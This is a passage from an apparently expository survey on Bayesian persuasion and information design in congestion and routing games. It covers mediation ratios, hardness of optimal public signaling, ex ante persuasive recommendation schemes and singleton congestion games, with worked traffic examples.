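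Vasserman and colleagues measure how close private recommendations can get to the optimum when drivers follow them only if it is in their interest. Their mediation ratio is the largest value, over a class of games, of the expected cost of the best obedient scheme divided by the expected cost of optimal routing. A ratio of 1 would mean that advice always works as well as control over the routes. The ratio never exceeds the price of anarchy, since the planner can always compute the equilibrium that full information would produce and recommend those routes.

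In their main model there are m parallel roads and a list of m cost functions that everybody knows. Chance decides which road gets which function, and every arrangement is equally likely. Suppose the planner sends a share αᵢ of the drivers to whichever road has cost cᵢ. A driver who hears "take road 3" concludes that road 3 has cost cᵢ with probability αᵢ, because a recommendation is more likely to point to a road that many drivers are on. If she obeys, she expects to pay Σᵢ αᵢ·cᵢ(αᵢ). She could also ignore the advice and choose at random among the other roads. Working out the cost of that alternative gives a simple condition: she obeys exactly when

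Σᵢ αᵢ·cᵢ(αᵢ) ≤ (1/m)·Σᵢ cᵢ(αᵢ).

The left side is the average cost per driver, and the right side is the average cost per road. In Pigou's network with an even split, both equal 3/4, so drivers who cannot tell the two roads apart will follow the optimal advice. Under full revelation, their average cost would be a third higher.

Advice doesn't always work so well. Let one road always cost 1/m, and let each of the others cost its load. Optimal routing puts a load of 1/(2m) on each of the congestible roads and the rest, a little over half of the traffic, on the constant road. The social cost is then (3m + 1)/(4m²). But a driver who receives a recommendation under this plan suspects that it points to the constant road, which is the slowest, and she would do better to pick another at random. With these cost functions the obedience condition simplifies to

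Σ (αᵢ − 1/m)² ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over the congestible roads. Every one of them must therefore carry a load of exactly 1/m, just as if the planner had said nothing, and the social cost is 1/m. Dividing by the optimum gives 4m/(3m + 1).

Vasserman and colleagues find that, with affine costs, the mediation ratio is 8/7 for two roads and 5/4 for five, and approaches the price of anarchy of 4/3 as the number of roads grows. The limit is the same if each road draws its cost function independently. In their example of this case, each of the m roads has a constant cost of 1/m with probability 2·log(m)/m, and otherwise a cost equal to its load.

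Advice helps much more when costs rise steeply. If the cost functions can be any nondecreasing functions, the price of anarchy is unbounded, but the mediation ratio on m roads is exactly m. To see that it can be this high, suppose each road costs 0 while it carries less than 1/m of the traffic and 1 otherwise. A planner who assigned routes would keep m − 1 roads just below the threshold and send everyone else down the last one, so only slightly more than 1/m of the drivers would incur any cost. Drivers would not follow advice to do this. If k roads are at or over the threshold, with k less than m, those roads together carry more than k/m of the traffic, so a driver who obeys expects a cost above k/m, while a road chosen at random costs k/m on average. Drivers will therefore obey only if every road carries exactly 1/m of the traffic, and then everyone incurs a cost of 1.

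These results depend on the assumption that drivers cannot tell the roads apart beforehand. The assumption suits two similar bridges better than a motorway and a country lane, and it limits what the planner can achieve. With a symmetric prior, a driver learns from a recommendation only that the road is more likely to be one to which the planner sends many drivers. In the two-link, two-state example, where the links differ, private recommendations reached the optimum. Vasserman and colleagues leave the mediation ratio of general road networks as an open question.

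Around the same time, economists began to apply Bayesian persuasion to traffic. In *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design* (2025, first version 2017), Das, Kamenica and Mirka show that a suitable information structure can reduce congestion and raise welfare when road conditions are uncertain. Kamenica's survey *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (2019) describes their simple example, in which drivers receive independent noisy signals about the state of traffic and the congestion externality disappears entirely. The private scheme for two links works in the same way, since each driver's recommendation in state 1 is like a coin toss. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis also find that full disclosure can increase congestion, and that a noisy public signal or coordinated recommendations can reduce it. *Avoiding Unintended Consequences* (2022) later gave closed-form bounds on the possible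 gain from public signals on parallel links.

### How far full revelation can fall short

Nachbar and Xu (2020), in *The Power of Signaling*, compare the best scheme with full revelation instead of with optimal routing. They prove that the ratio of the cost under full revelation to the cost under the best scheme is at most the price of anarchy. The bound holds for public signals, obedient private signals and schemes that are only ex ante persuasive, and they give examples that reach it. With affine costs, therefore, no information policy can reduce travel time by more than a quarter compared with full revelation.

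Braess's network shows how a public policy can come close to that limit. Suppose the shortcut from v to w is free on nine days in ten, and on the tenth day a blockage adds 10 to its travel time. If the planner tells everyone the truth, all drivers use the shortcut on the good days and their trips take 2. On the bad days they avoid it and their trips take 3/2, so the average is 1.95. If the planner says nothing, the shortcut has an expected delay of 1. A driver who took it would expect a trip of 1/2 + 1 + 1/2 = 2, while the other routes take 3/2, so nobody uses it. The average travel time is then 3/2, the same as under optimal routing.

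Expected travel time under full revelation is therefore 1.3 times what it is when the planner reveals nothing. As the blockage becomes rarer and its delay grows to keep the expected delay the same, the ratio approaches 4/3. The planner doesn't have to close the shortcut, because drivers avoid it when they think it might be blocked.

However, every driver would gain by learning more. A driver who learned privately that the shortcut was open would finish the trip in 1 instead of 3/2. A rival app could attract users by reporting the shortcut's condition, but once everyone used it, each trip on a good day would take 2. Kamenica suggests one way that withholding information could survive competition. If a routing service depends on data from its own users, the market may end up with one provider, which could withhold some information without fear that a competitor would displace it.

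Silence has no similar guarantee. Suppose there are two parallel roads, each with travel time equal to its load. One of them, equally likely to be either, has a blockage that adds D to its travel time. Under full revelation everyone takes the open road, and the travel time is 1. Under silence the drivers split evenly, and their average travel time is D/2 + 1/2, which grows without bound as D increases. A planner who knows only that travel times are affine in load should therefore choose full revelation over silence.

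### Full revelation as an approximation algorithm

Bhaskar, Cheng and colleagues had already proved the upper bound for public signals in road networks in *Hardness Results for Signaling in Bayesian Zero-Sum and Network Routing Games* (2016). The cost of full revelation is at most the price of anarchy times the cost of the best scheme. To prove this, let C_θ(x) be the social cost of a traffic pattern x in state θ, and let ρ be the price of anarchy for the network's class of cost functions. Let x^θ be the equilibrium when everyone knows that the state is θ, and o^θ the optimal pattern in that state. For any public scheme, let τ(μ) be the probability that it induces belief μ.

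1. Drivers who hold belief μ settle into some equilibrium x^μ. They do not know the state, so the same pattern forms in every state, and C(μ) = Σ_θ μ(θ)·C_θ(x^μ).
2. No pattern costs less than the optimal one in any state, so C_θ(x^μ) ≥ C_θ(o^θ).
3. By the definition of the price of anarchy, C_θ(o^θ) ≥ C_θ(x^θ)/ρ.
4. The first three steps together give C(μ) ≥ Σ_θ μ(θ)·C_θ(x^θ)/ρ for every belief.
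5. Now average over the signals. The beliefs average to the prior, so Σ_μ τ(μ)·μ(θ) = μ₀(θ), and the cost of the scheme is at least Σ_θ μ₀(θ)·C_θ(x^θ)/ρ.

The last expression is the cost of full revelation divided by ρ, which proves the claim. For affine costs, ρ is 4/3 on every network and with any number of states.

Step 2 compares the scheme with optimal routing, which is a stricter benchmark than the best scheme. The same argument works for private signals, because they also lead to some traffic pattern in each state, and the cost of that pattern is at least the optimal cost. The proof also shows that full revelation is as bad as the bound only if selfish routing is at its worst in nearly every state that matters and some scheme gets nearly all drivers onto optimal routes.

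A planner can replace the 4/3 bound with one computed for its own network. The equilibrium and the optimal pattern in each state are solutions of convex programs, which a computer can solve for a moderate number of states. If full revelation is 5% worse than optimal routing on average, no scheme can improve on it by more than that, and the planner may decide that secrecy isn't worth the trouble. In the example with two links and two states, this comparison caps the possible saving at 12.5%, and the best public scheme achieves more than two thirds of that.

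Full revelation is an approximation algorithm with ratio 4/3. It needs almost no computation, because the planner just reports what it observes. One would expect a more sophisticated algorithm to do better.

### Roads worth closing

Bhaskar and colleagues prove that, for any ε > 0, it is NP-hard to find a public scheme whose cost is within a factor of 4/3 − ε of the best, even if all drivers share one origin and one destination and all costs are affine. They also prove hardness results for signaling in zero-sum games.

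The proof starts from a problem in which an authority can charge a toll on each road to minimise drivers' total loss, counting both their time and the tolls they pay. Because the tolls count as a loss, they can help only by changing which roads people use. In Braess's network, a high toll on the shortcut has the same effect as closing it, and nobody pays the toll.

Bhaskar and colleagues rely on two results about tolls from a 2006 paper. First, some optimal set of tolls uses only the values zero and infinity, so the authority's problem amounts to choosing which roads to close. Second, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to come within a factor of 4/3 − ε of the optimal tolls on networks with affine costs. Charging no tolls already comes within a factor of 4/3, since even the best tolls can't bring the cost below that of optimal routing. So, under the same assumption,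 no efficient algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee than charging no tolls.

To extend this hardness result to signaling, one has to build a signaling game in which a good scheme would identify which roads to close. In the Braess example with a rare blockage, the belief that a road might be blocked worked like closing it. The construction applies this effect to every road at once.

### Belief as a toll

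Take a network with m edges and one unit of traffic from s to t, and let L be its equilibrium cost without tolls. Make two copies of it. Add a new origin with a free edge to the start of each copy, and a new destination with a free edge from the end of each, so that drivers can cross either copy.

In each state of the new game, exactly one edge has a blockage, which adds 8m³L to its cost. The prior gives each of the 2m edges inside the copies a probability of 1/m² and splits the remaining 1 − 2/m equally between the two entrances, the edges that lead from the new origin into the copies. So usually one entrance is blocked and the other copy has no blockage.

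A driver with belief μ expects edge e to cost

cₑ(x) + μ(e)·8m³L,

where μ(e) is the probability she gives to a blockage on e. The second term doesn't depend on traffic, so it affects her choice of route exactly as a toll would. Even a belief of 1/m² adds 8mL, far more than the trip costs, so drivers avoid any road about which they have that much doubt.

#### From good tolls to a good scheme

Let K be the set of roads that an optimal authority would close in the original network, and let L* be the cost after the closures. The planner needs two signals, A and B. It sends A when the blockage is at the entrance of copy 2, on a road of copy 1 that is in K, or on a road of copy 2 that is not in K. Otherwise it sends B.

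Drivers who hear A know that the roads of copy 1 outside K are clear. They consider the roads of copy 1 in K and the entrance to copy 2 too risky to use. So they all cross copy 1 as though the authority had closed K, and the cost is L*. Signal B has the same effect with the copies exchanged, so the expected cost of the scheme is L*.

With Braess's network as the original, m is 5, L is 2 and the constant is 2,000. The blockage is at each entrance with probability 30% and on each of the ten roads inside the copies with probability 4%. The only road worth closing is the shortcut. After signal A, drivers believe the blockage is at the entrance of copy 2 with probability 60%, and on the shortcut of copy 1 or any one of the four ordinary roads of copy 2 with probability 8% each. The shortcut of copy 1 then has an expected delay of 160. Everyone uses the two ordinary routes of copy 1, with a delay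 of 3/2.

The second copy is necessary because beliefs must average to the prior. If one signal makes drivers less suspicious of some roads, another must make them more suspicious of those roads. With a single copy, drivers who received that other signal would have no good route. With two copies, the planner can shift the suspicion onto roads that drivers already avoid because they believe the entrance is blocked.

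#### From a good scheme to good tolls

The reduction also needs the converse, that good tolls can be derived from any good scheme. Suppose a scheme has expected cost L′. If L′ is more than L, the authority can charge nothing. Otherwise, the probability that a signal leaves on the two entrances together averages 1 − 2/m over all signals. Since this is close to 1, the signals that leave at least 1/m on the entrances have a total probability of at least 1 − 4/m.

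At least one of those other signals has a cost of at most L′/(1 − 4/m), since otherwise they alone would bring the average above L′. The belief that this signal induces puts probability at least 1/(2m) on one of the entrances, which adds at least 4m²L to the cost of entering there. All drivers therefore use the other copy, where the terms μ(e)·8m³L act as tolls. The traffic in that copy is an equilibrium of the original network with these tolls, and its total cost, including tolls, is at most L′/(1 − 4/m).

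Now suppose a polynomial-time algorithm always found a scheme within a factor of 4/3 − ε of the best. The best scheme costs at most L*, so the algorithm would yield tolls within a factor of (4/3 − ε)/(1 − 4/m) of the optimum. The extra factor, 1/(1 − 4/m), is about 1.004 with 1,000 edges and approaches 1 as the network grows. In large enough networks the whole ratio is therefore below 4/3, which the theorem on tolls rules out unless P = NP.

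The good scheme in this construction is simple, with two signals and no randomness, but it is hard for the algorithm to find because writing it down requires knowing K.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem implies that full revelation is far from optimal on hard networks. Suppose a planner runs some polynomial-time algorithm and then uses either its scheme or full revelation, whichever gives the lower travel time. Unless P = NP, there are networks on which the resulting travel time is still more than 4/3 − ε times that of the best scheme. Full revelation gives at least as high a travel time on these networks. The best scheme would therefore save nearly a quarter of the travel time under full revelation, and the algorithm achieves almost none of that saving.

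But these are worst cases, and the construction is unlike most real road networks. Its blockages are thousands of times longer than a normal trip, and the planner has to precisely control the drivers' beliefs about every road. The difficulty also comes from networks in which it is hard to tell which roads are worth closing. On parallel roads, by contrast, closing a road never helps, because the remaining roads have to carry the same traffic, and the toll problem becomes trivial. Griesbach and colleagues later found classes of networks on which a planner can compute the best public scheme efficiently.

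The proof also relies on having many states. Its game has 2m + 2 states on a network with 2m + 4 edges, or almost one per edge. An authority that worries about one bridge or a handful of possible closures faces far fewer states, and the theorem does not settle whether its problem is hard. Having few states doesn't by itself make the problem easy, because an exponential number of supports can arise with only two.

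The theorem also does not cover private signals. The converse half of the proof treats the belief a signal induces as a set of tolls that every driver faces. If drivers receive different advice, they have no common belief and so no common tolls. Private advice can also bring the cost below what tolls achieve, as it does in Pigou's network, where no toll helps if toll payments count as a loss.

Navigation services can improve the equilibrium on some parallel links. In the accident example of Vasserman and colleagues, random recommendations save almost three minutes per trip compared with the full-information equilibrium. In reviewing earlier work, Bhaskar and colleagues cite the mediation ratio and write that these services cannot improve the equilibrium at all on parallel links. That is true of the examples in which the ratio reaches its maximum, but not of parallel links in general.

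## Recommendations that drivers accept in advance, 2020

The hardness theorem of Bhaskar and colleagues concerns public signals to a continuum of drivers. Castiglioni and colleagues study finitely many drivers who receive private route recommendations. Each driver decides whether to use the recommendation service before seeing any advice, so the scheme only has to be ex ante persuasive, meaning that a driver's average travel time with the service must be no longer than it would be on any one fixed route. The comparison is with a fixed route because a driver who declines the service sees neither the state nor the advice.

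Two papers introduced this condition to persuasion in 2019. Xu (2019), in *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities*, motivates it with software that a user either adopts or abandons. Celli, Coniglio and Gatti (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Sequential Games*, apply it to receivers who move one after another. With only one state, the condition defines a coarse correlated equilibrium, a concept from the 1970s in which players accept or reject a lottery over joint actions before they know its outcome.

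### Three researchers at an airport

In Castiglioni and colleagues' example, three researchers have to drive from Haneda airport to Yokohama. Road A has a travel time of 30x if x of them use it. Road B normally has a travel time of x, but road works raise it to 100, and the two conditions are equally likely. The service sends all three over B in normal conditions. During road works, it picks one of them at random for B and sends the other two over A.

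A researcher who uses the service has a travel time of 3 in normal conditions. During road works, her travel time is 60 with probability 2/3 and 100 with probability 1/3, so her overall average is about 38. She accepts the recommendations in advance because her expected travel time would be 50 if she always took A and 51.5 if she always took B.

| Policy | Total time, normal | Total time, road works | Expected total |
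|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 34 | 230 | 132 |
| Full revelation | 9 | 270 | 139.5 |
| Recommendations | 9 | 220 | 114.5 |

Full revelation is worse here than giving no information, because all three researchers take A when they know about the road works. The recommendations achieve the lowest possible total in both conditions.

In the example, drivers would follow the recommendations even without committing in advance. A researcher who hears "take B" believes with probability 3/4 that conditions are normal, and expects 27.25 on B against 45 on A. One who hears "take A" knows about the road works and prefers 60 on A to 100 on B. With only two routes, drivers would likewise follow the recommendations of any ex ante persuasive scheme.

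With three routes, commitment can reduce total travel time even when nothing about the network is uncertain. Suppose three drivers can choose between two short roads, each of which takes 10 minutes times the number of drivers on it, and a long road that always takes 25 minutes. The lowest total is 45 minutes, with one driver on each road, but the driver on the long road would rather join someone on a short one, which would take 20. No obedient scheme uses the long road, because at least one short road always has an expected time of 20 minutes or less. The best obedient total is therefore 50 minutes, which the drivers also reach without any service.

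Now suppose the service assigns the three roads at random every day. A driver who uses it expects a trip of (10 + 10 + 25)/3 = 15 minutes. If she always took the same short road, she would have it to herself one day in three and share it on the others, for an average of 16.7 minutes. She therefore accepts the service, and the drivers' total travel time falls to 45 minutes. Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta (2014), in *Coarse correlated equilibria in an abatement game*, prove a similar result for nations that decide how much pollution to cut. A lottery that the nations accept in advance can improve on the ordinary equilibrium of that game, although obedient recommendations cannot.

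### A program with too many variables

The planner's problem is again a linear program with a variable φ(a | θ) for every state and every list of routes. The ex ante condition has one constraint per driver and route, which can also be an exponential number, but Castiglioni and colleagues replace these constraints with a few for each edge. Let dₚ(e) be the expected cost of edge e to driver p if she takes it whatever the service recommends. This is the average of cₑ(xₑ) over the lists that already put her on e, and of cₑ(xₑ + 1) over the others. For each driver p and node v, add a variable Dₚ(v) and require

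Dₚ(t) = 0,

Dₚ(v) ≤ dₚ(e) + Dₚ(v′) for every edge e from v to v′,

expected cost of p under the scheme ≤ Dₚ(s).

The second line keeps Dₚ(v) no higher than the minimum cost of travelling from v to t, so the third guarantees that no driver would do better on a fixed route than by using the service. For 50 drivers on the road with 30 successive sections and two lanes in each, there are about 3,050 constraints, but the number of variables per state has 452 digits.

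A linear program with few constraints and many variables has a dual with few variables and many constraints, and the two have the same optimal value. Here the dual has a price λₚ ≥ 0 for each driver's third line, a price zₚ,ₑ ≥ 0 for each of her edge constraints, and a number w_θ for each state. The prices zₚ,ₑ must form a flow of λₚ units from s to t, so they describe a mixture of routes that p might take on her own. The dual maximises Σ_θ w_θ subject to

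w_θ ≤ μ₀(θ)·[S(a, θ) + Σₚ λₚ·cₚ(a, θ) − Σₚ Σₑ zₚ,ₑ·cₑ,θ(xₑ + 1 if p is not on e)]

for every state θ and every list a. The bracket is the social cost with a correction for incentives. A list costs more in this sense if it makes following the advice expensive, and less if it makes independent driving expensive. Any choice of prices gives a lower bound on the cost of every ex ante persuasive scheme.

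One can solve the dual without writing down all these constraints by using a separation oracle, a procedure that takes proposed prices and either finds a constraint they violate or certifies that there is none. Here the oracle has to find, for each state, the list with the lowest corrected cost and compare that cost with w_θ. Xu found the same connection in a simpler setting, where receivers choose between two actions and don't affect one another. There, one can compute the best scheme in polynomial time exactly when one can maximise the sender's objective minus any linear function.

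### Where symmetry and affine costs matter

Searching all lists for the lowest-cost one would take exponential time. Castiglioni and colleagues avoid this search when all drivers share one origin and one destination and costs are affine.

If the drivers are interchangeable, rotating the prices in any solution of the dual, so that each driver gets the next driver's prices, yields another solution with the same value. Because the constraints are linear, the average over all such rotations is also a solution with that value, and it gives every driver the same price λ and the same edge prices zₑ. The corrected cost of a list then depends only on the number of drivers on each edge. In the planner's scheme, this corresponds to choosing the loads and then assigning drivers to routes at random.

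If prices differed between drivers, it would matter who is on each edge as well as how many, and the oracle would have to search lists again.

Affine costs matter in the next step. Write α and β for the coefficients of edge e in the state under consideration and x for its load. With n drivers, the edge contributes

(1 + λ)(αx² + βx) − zₑ·[x(αx + β) + (n − x)(α(x + 1) + β)].

The square bracket is the sum of every driver's cost on e, including the n − x drivers who would have to join it. The αx² terms cancel, leaving α(n − 1)x + nα + nβ, which is linear in x. This is because a driver who ignores the advice meets each of the n − 1 others on e with probability x/n, so her expected cost there rises linearly with x. The edge's contribution is therefore a convex quadratic for any prices.

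If the cost were x² instead, the square bracket would contain the term (n − 2)x². The contribution could then fall at an increasing rate over part of its range, and the next step would fail. Castiglioni and colleagues point out that with arbitrary cost functions the problem is NP-hard even for identical drivers, because finding the best assignment of routes is already hard. That argument does not cover costs like x², for which the best assignment is easy to find.

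For convex contributions, the oracle's task is a minimum-cost flow problem: send n units from s to t through a network whose edges have capacities and costs per unit, as cheaply as possible. The construction replaces each edge by n parallel copies that can each carry one driver. Copy i costs as much as the i-th driver adds to the edge's contribution,

(1 + λ)(α(2i − 1) + β) − zₑα(n − 1).

These costs never fall as i increases, so a minimum-cost flow fills the copies in order, and their total cost is correct for any load. Because the capacities are integers, standard algorithms find an optimal integer flow, which splits into n routes. A fractional flow would not identify a violated constraint, because it doesn't correspond to any list of routes.

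In the example with two short roads and a long one, suppose λ = 1/2 and the price is 1/4 on each short road and 0 on the long one. The copies of a short road have costs of 10, 40 and 70, and each copy of the long road has a cost of 37.5. The minimum-cost flow puts one driver on each road. Adding the constant terms gives a corrected cost of 42.5 minutes, so no ex ante persuasive scheme can have a lower total. With all prices at zero, the bound rises to 45, which the random assignment attains.

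The ellipsoid method maintains an ellipsoid that must contain the optimal prices and gives its centre to the oracle. A violated constraint rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the method encloses the remaining half in a smaller ellipsoid. If the oracle finds no violation, the method looks for a higher value of the objective. It finds the optimal value after polynomially many rounds. The planner can then build an optimal scheme by solving the original linear program with only the variables for the lists of routes that the oracle returned and their rotations.

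Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2011) had earlier used the dual and the averaging step in *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games*, for identical players who each choose a single resource, without uncertainty. They note that column generation can replace the ellipsoid method, which is slow in practice. Column generation starts with a few lists, solves the resulting small program, and uses the oracle to find the next list to add.

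Polynomial time here means polynomial in the number of states, because the oracle solves one flow problem for each state. An authority monitoring 20 roads, any of which may be closed, faces about a million states, so the theorem is less useful to it than to an authority monitoring a single bridge.

### Drivers with different options

Most real drivers don't share an origin and a destination. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that finding the best ex ante persuasive scheme is NP-hard when drivers' origins and destinations differ, even if there is only one state, costs are affine, and each driver uses a single resource. With only one state, the planner knows nothing that the drivers don't, so the difficulty comes entirely from coordinating drivers whose options differ.

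The construction starts from a 3SAT formula with m clauses, each joining three literals by "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The game has a main road whose cost equals its load, and z drivers who can use only that road, where z is a very high power of m. Each literal has its own road, whose cost is z + 1 with one driver and rises by a tiny ε with each additional driver. Each variable has one driver, who can take the main road or either of the variable's two literal roads. Each clause has three drivers, who can take the roads of its literals.

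A variable's driver who takes the main road delays z others, so the planner wants to keep all such drivers off it. But the driver's own delay there is only z + 1 if no other variable's driver joins her, so she accepts a literal road only if she is almost always alone on it. The clause drivers must then use the remaining literal roads. A literal counts as true if no variable's driver is on its road. Every clause has drivers on the road of one of its literals, and that literal must be true, so a scheme with a low enough social cost gives a satisfying assignment.

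The reduction also has to show that a satisfying assignment gives such a scheme, which requires the planner to randomize. The planner can send each variable's driver to the road of the false literal and the clause drivers to the roads of true ones. But if the clause drivers crowd together, they would rather join the lone driver on a false literal's road. To deter them, the game includes a large group of filler drivers for each literal, who normally use their own side roads. With a very small probability, the planner sends the fillers of every false literal onto that literal's road and moves the variables' drivers to the main road. A clause driver who always took a false literal's road would then sometimes face an enormous queue, which on average would delay her more than the crowding does.

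No fixed list of routes contains such a threat. A reduction that used only fixed lists could not have worked anyway, because a planner who ignores incentives in these games can find the optimal assignment in polynomial time with a minimum-cost flow.

The preprint's constants need correcting. It gives each group of fillers two side roads, but a filler would then do better to take the same side road every day, since that road is empty whenever the other fillers are sent away. With about 8m side roads per group, a rarer threat and a larger z, the fillers accept the scheme and the argument works.

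Castiglioni and colleagues turn the game into a road network by making each resource an edge and giving every driver her own origin and destination, with zero-cost links to the edges she may use. A city with a few large groups of identical commuters lies between the cases the two theorems cover. The averaging step still works within each group, but the groups share edges, so the oracle's problem is no longer a single minimum-cost flow.

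### Approximate schemes for different drivers

Castiglioni and colleagues left approximation for future work, and nobody seems to have published an algorithm for the asymmetric case since. Known results still give a guarantee of 5/2 for affine costs. For each state, the planner can compute recommendations that drivers would obey even if they knew the state. *Fair Interventions in Weighted Congestion Games* (2023) shows how to do this in polynomial time for a related problem with taxes. It uses an algorithm by Jiang and Leyton-Brown whose output mixes only polynomially many lists. A scheme that uses these recommendations in each state is obedient and hence ex ante persuasive.

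To bound its cost in one state, let yₑ be the loads under the best assignment of routes and xₑ the random loads under the scheme. No driver would gain by switching to her route in the best assignment, so the expected social cost E[S] satisfies

E[S] ≤ Σₑ E[yₑ·cₑ(xₑ + 1)].

For whole numbers, y(x + 1) is at most 5y²/3 + x²/3. With affine costs, the right side is therefore at most 5/3 of the optimal cost plus a third of E[S], so E[S] is at most 5/2 of the optimal cost. By the same bound, the drivers' commitment cannot lower the cost of an ex ante persuasive scheme below 2/5 of the best obedient scheme's cost. Celli and colleagues give a two-receiver example showing that the advantage of commitment can be unbounded in other kinds of games.

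A planner who can charge tolls has better guarantees. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (Paccagnan, 2021) proves that, even when the planner assigns routes directly, approximating the optimum to better than a factor that depends only on the cost functions is NP-hard, and that suitable taxes achieve this factor in every coarse correlated equilibrium. But taxes change what drivers pay, so the result doesn't carry over to a planner who can only inform them.

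### The driver on the long road

Ex ante persuasion assumes that a driver who has accepted the service follows every recommendation. On the network with two short roads and a long one, the service sends her down the long road every third day, even though she could save five minutes on those days by ignoring the recommendation.

Castiglioni and colleagues' weakest argument for the assumption is the comparison with adopting an app, since a driver can keep the app and still ignore it when it recommends a longer route. Reputation can make her obey if the service notices disobedience and reacts. Suppose it excludes her permanently after one lapse, and the other two drivers continue as before. She gains 5 minutes once and loses 1.7 minutes on every later day, so she obeys if she values tomorrow at least three quarters as much as today. An app that tracks its users could enforce this, but a company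 that depends on having many users would probably not want to. Celli and colleagues also justify the condition on the grounds that the stricter one makes most of these design problems intractable, but that gives the driver no reason to comply.

The assumption fits much better if the service acts for its users. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, interpret coarse correlated equilibrium as delegation to an intermediary that chooses on the players' behalf and cannot punish those who opt out. A fleet operator that dispatches vehicles is in this position, as is a self-driving car. If the intermediary could also punish a driver who opted out, for example by sending its remaining users onto her road, it could sustain more outcomes.

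People may not accept such lotteries. In *Nash versus coarse correlation*, Georgalos, Ray and Sen Gupta (2020) ran a laboratory game with a single equilibrium that pays each of two players 3. The players could instead commit to a device that picks one of three outcomes at random and pays each of them 3.33 on average. Most rejected it and played the equilibrium, although they accepted a lottery with the same payoffs when no other player was involved. Playing repeatedly with the same partner did not make them more willing to commit. Georgalos and colleagues suggest that people may dislike unequal outcomes or doubt that the other player will commit.

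A traffic service can offer more than this device because it also knows about the road works, but it has to ask one researcher in three to drive through them. In the same study, subjects did follow recommendations that were in their interest at the time.

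## Players who each choose one resource, 2021–2022

Ex ante persuasion requires players to give up the right to refuse a particular recommendation. In *Algorithmic Information Design in Multi-Player Games*, Zhou, Nguyen and Xu (2021) let players keep that right but simplify the game so that each player uses exactly one resource, as in the games Castiglioni and colleagues used to study a leading player. Ride-hailing drivers choosing an area of a city and online sellers choosing a product category play roughly this kind of game. The platform knows more about demand than they do, and each one earns less as more of them make the same choice.

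In a singleton congestion game, each of N players chooses one of R resources, and some players may have fewer options than others. A resource's cost depends on the state and the number of users, and never falls as more players use it. If all players have the same options, the game is symmetric and equivalent to N drivers choosing among R parallel links.

Computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can find an equilibrium in which nobody randomises for congestion games in general. Ieong, McGrew and colleagues showed in *Fast and Compact* that, for singleton games, one can efficiently find the equilibrium of this kind with the lowest social cost. So any remaining difficulty for the planner comes from choosing what to reveal.

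### Two players and three links

In Zhou and colleagues' example, two players each choose one of three links. One of the first two links is good and the other is bad, with equal probability for each. The good link has a cost of 0 for a single user and 1 for each of two users. The bad link always has a cost of 2, and the third link always has a cost of 1.2 − ε, where ε is tiny and positive.

Under full revelation, both players take the good link, because sharing it has a lower cost than using the third link, and the social cost is 2. If the planner reveals nothing, each of the first two links has an expected cost of 1 for a player using it alone. The players take one each, and the social cost is again 2.

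A public signal that is sometimes wrong gives a lower social cost. Suppose it indicates one of the first two links and is correct with probability 0.8. A player alone on that link has an expected cost of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If both players took it, each would have an expected cost of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, slightly more than the cost of the third link. So one player takes the indicated link, the other takes the third, and the social cost is 1.6 − ε.

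With private signals, the planner can tell one randomly chosen player which link is good and tell the other nothing. The informed player takes the good link and has zero cost. On either of the first two links, the uninformed player would share the good link half the time and be on the bad one otherwise, for an expected cost of 1.5, so she takes the third link. The social cost is 1.2 − ε, the lowest possible even if the planner assigned the links.

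The gap between public and private signals can be much wider. In an example from the three researchers' poster *Algorithmic Information Design for Singleton Congestion Games* (2022), N drivers each choose a stadium, a theatre or a grocery store. The stadium is the good venue on game days, which have probability 0.6, and the theatre is the good venue otherwise. The good venue costs each driver 0, or 1 if all N drivers go there. The bad venue costs 2, and the grocery store always costs 1 + ε.

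With 100 drivers and ε = 0.1, full revelation sends everyone to the good venue, at a total cost of 100. If the planner informs everyone except one random driver, 99 drivers pay nothing, the uninformed one goes to the grocery store, and the total is 1.1. The best public signal leaves drivers 90% sure which venue is good, so 99 of them go to the likelier venue, at an expected cost of 0.2 each, and one goes to the grocery store.

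| Policy | Two players, three links | 100 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 2 | 80.3 |
| Full revelation | 2 | 100 |
| Best public scheme | about 1.6 | 20.9 |
| Private scheme | about 1.2 | 1.1 |

### Which equilibrium the players reach

The planner in the three-link example might try to improve the public signal by making it right with probability 0.8 + ε. With one player on the named link and one on the third, the social cost would fall to 1.6 − 3ε. But sharing the named link would cost a player exactly as much as taking the third, so it is also an equilibrium for both players to share it, at a social cost of 2.4 − 2ε. If ε is 0.01, the same signal leads to a social cost of either 1.57 or 2.38. The figure of 20.9 in the table depends on a similar tie, because with 10% doubt it is also an equilibrium for all 100 drivers to go to the same venue, at a total cost of 110.

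In symmetric singleton games, equilibria with different loads occur only at beliefs where some player is indifferent between two resources. A planner can avoid these ties by making the signal slightly less reliable, with almost no loss. *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (2024) proves that all pure equilibria of such a game have the same potential, so assuming that players reach the equilibrium with the lowest potential does not predict the outcome at a tie.

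If players have different options, several equilibria can exist without ties. Suppose a narrow bridge takes 10 minutes if one driver uses it and 100 minutes each if two do. Ann can use the bridge or a side road that takes 20 minutes, and Bob can use the bridge or a motorway that takes 90. If Bob uses the bridge, Ann prefers the side road, and their total travel time is 30 minutes. If Ann uses the bridge, Bob prefers the motorway, and the total is 100. Both outcomes are equilibria, and they remain so after a small change in the drivers' beliefs.

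The value of a public scheme depends on which equilibrium follows each signal. Earlier work on public signals avoided this problem by studying games with a unique equilibrium or receivers who don't affect one another. Zhou and colleagues design their algorithms under the optimistic convention that players reach the equilibrium with the lowest social cost. The planner could announce this equilibrium together with the signal. Neither Ann nor Bob would then gain by departing from it alone, although Ann would prefer the other equilibrium.

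### Public signals with few resources

Zhou and colleagues prove that a planner can compute the best public scheme in polynomial time if the number of resources is constant, even when there are many players and states.

They work with the dual of the planner's problem, which sets a price for each state. To solve it, an algorithm must be able to find, for any given prices, the belief that minimizes the equilibrium cost minus the expected price. This is hard because the equilibrium cost is in general neither convex nor concave in the belief.

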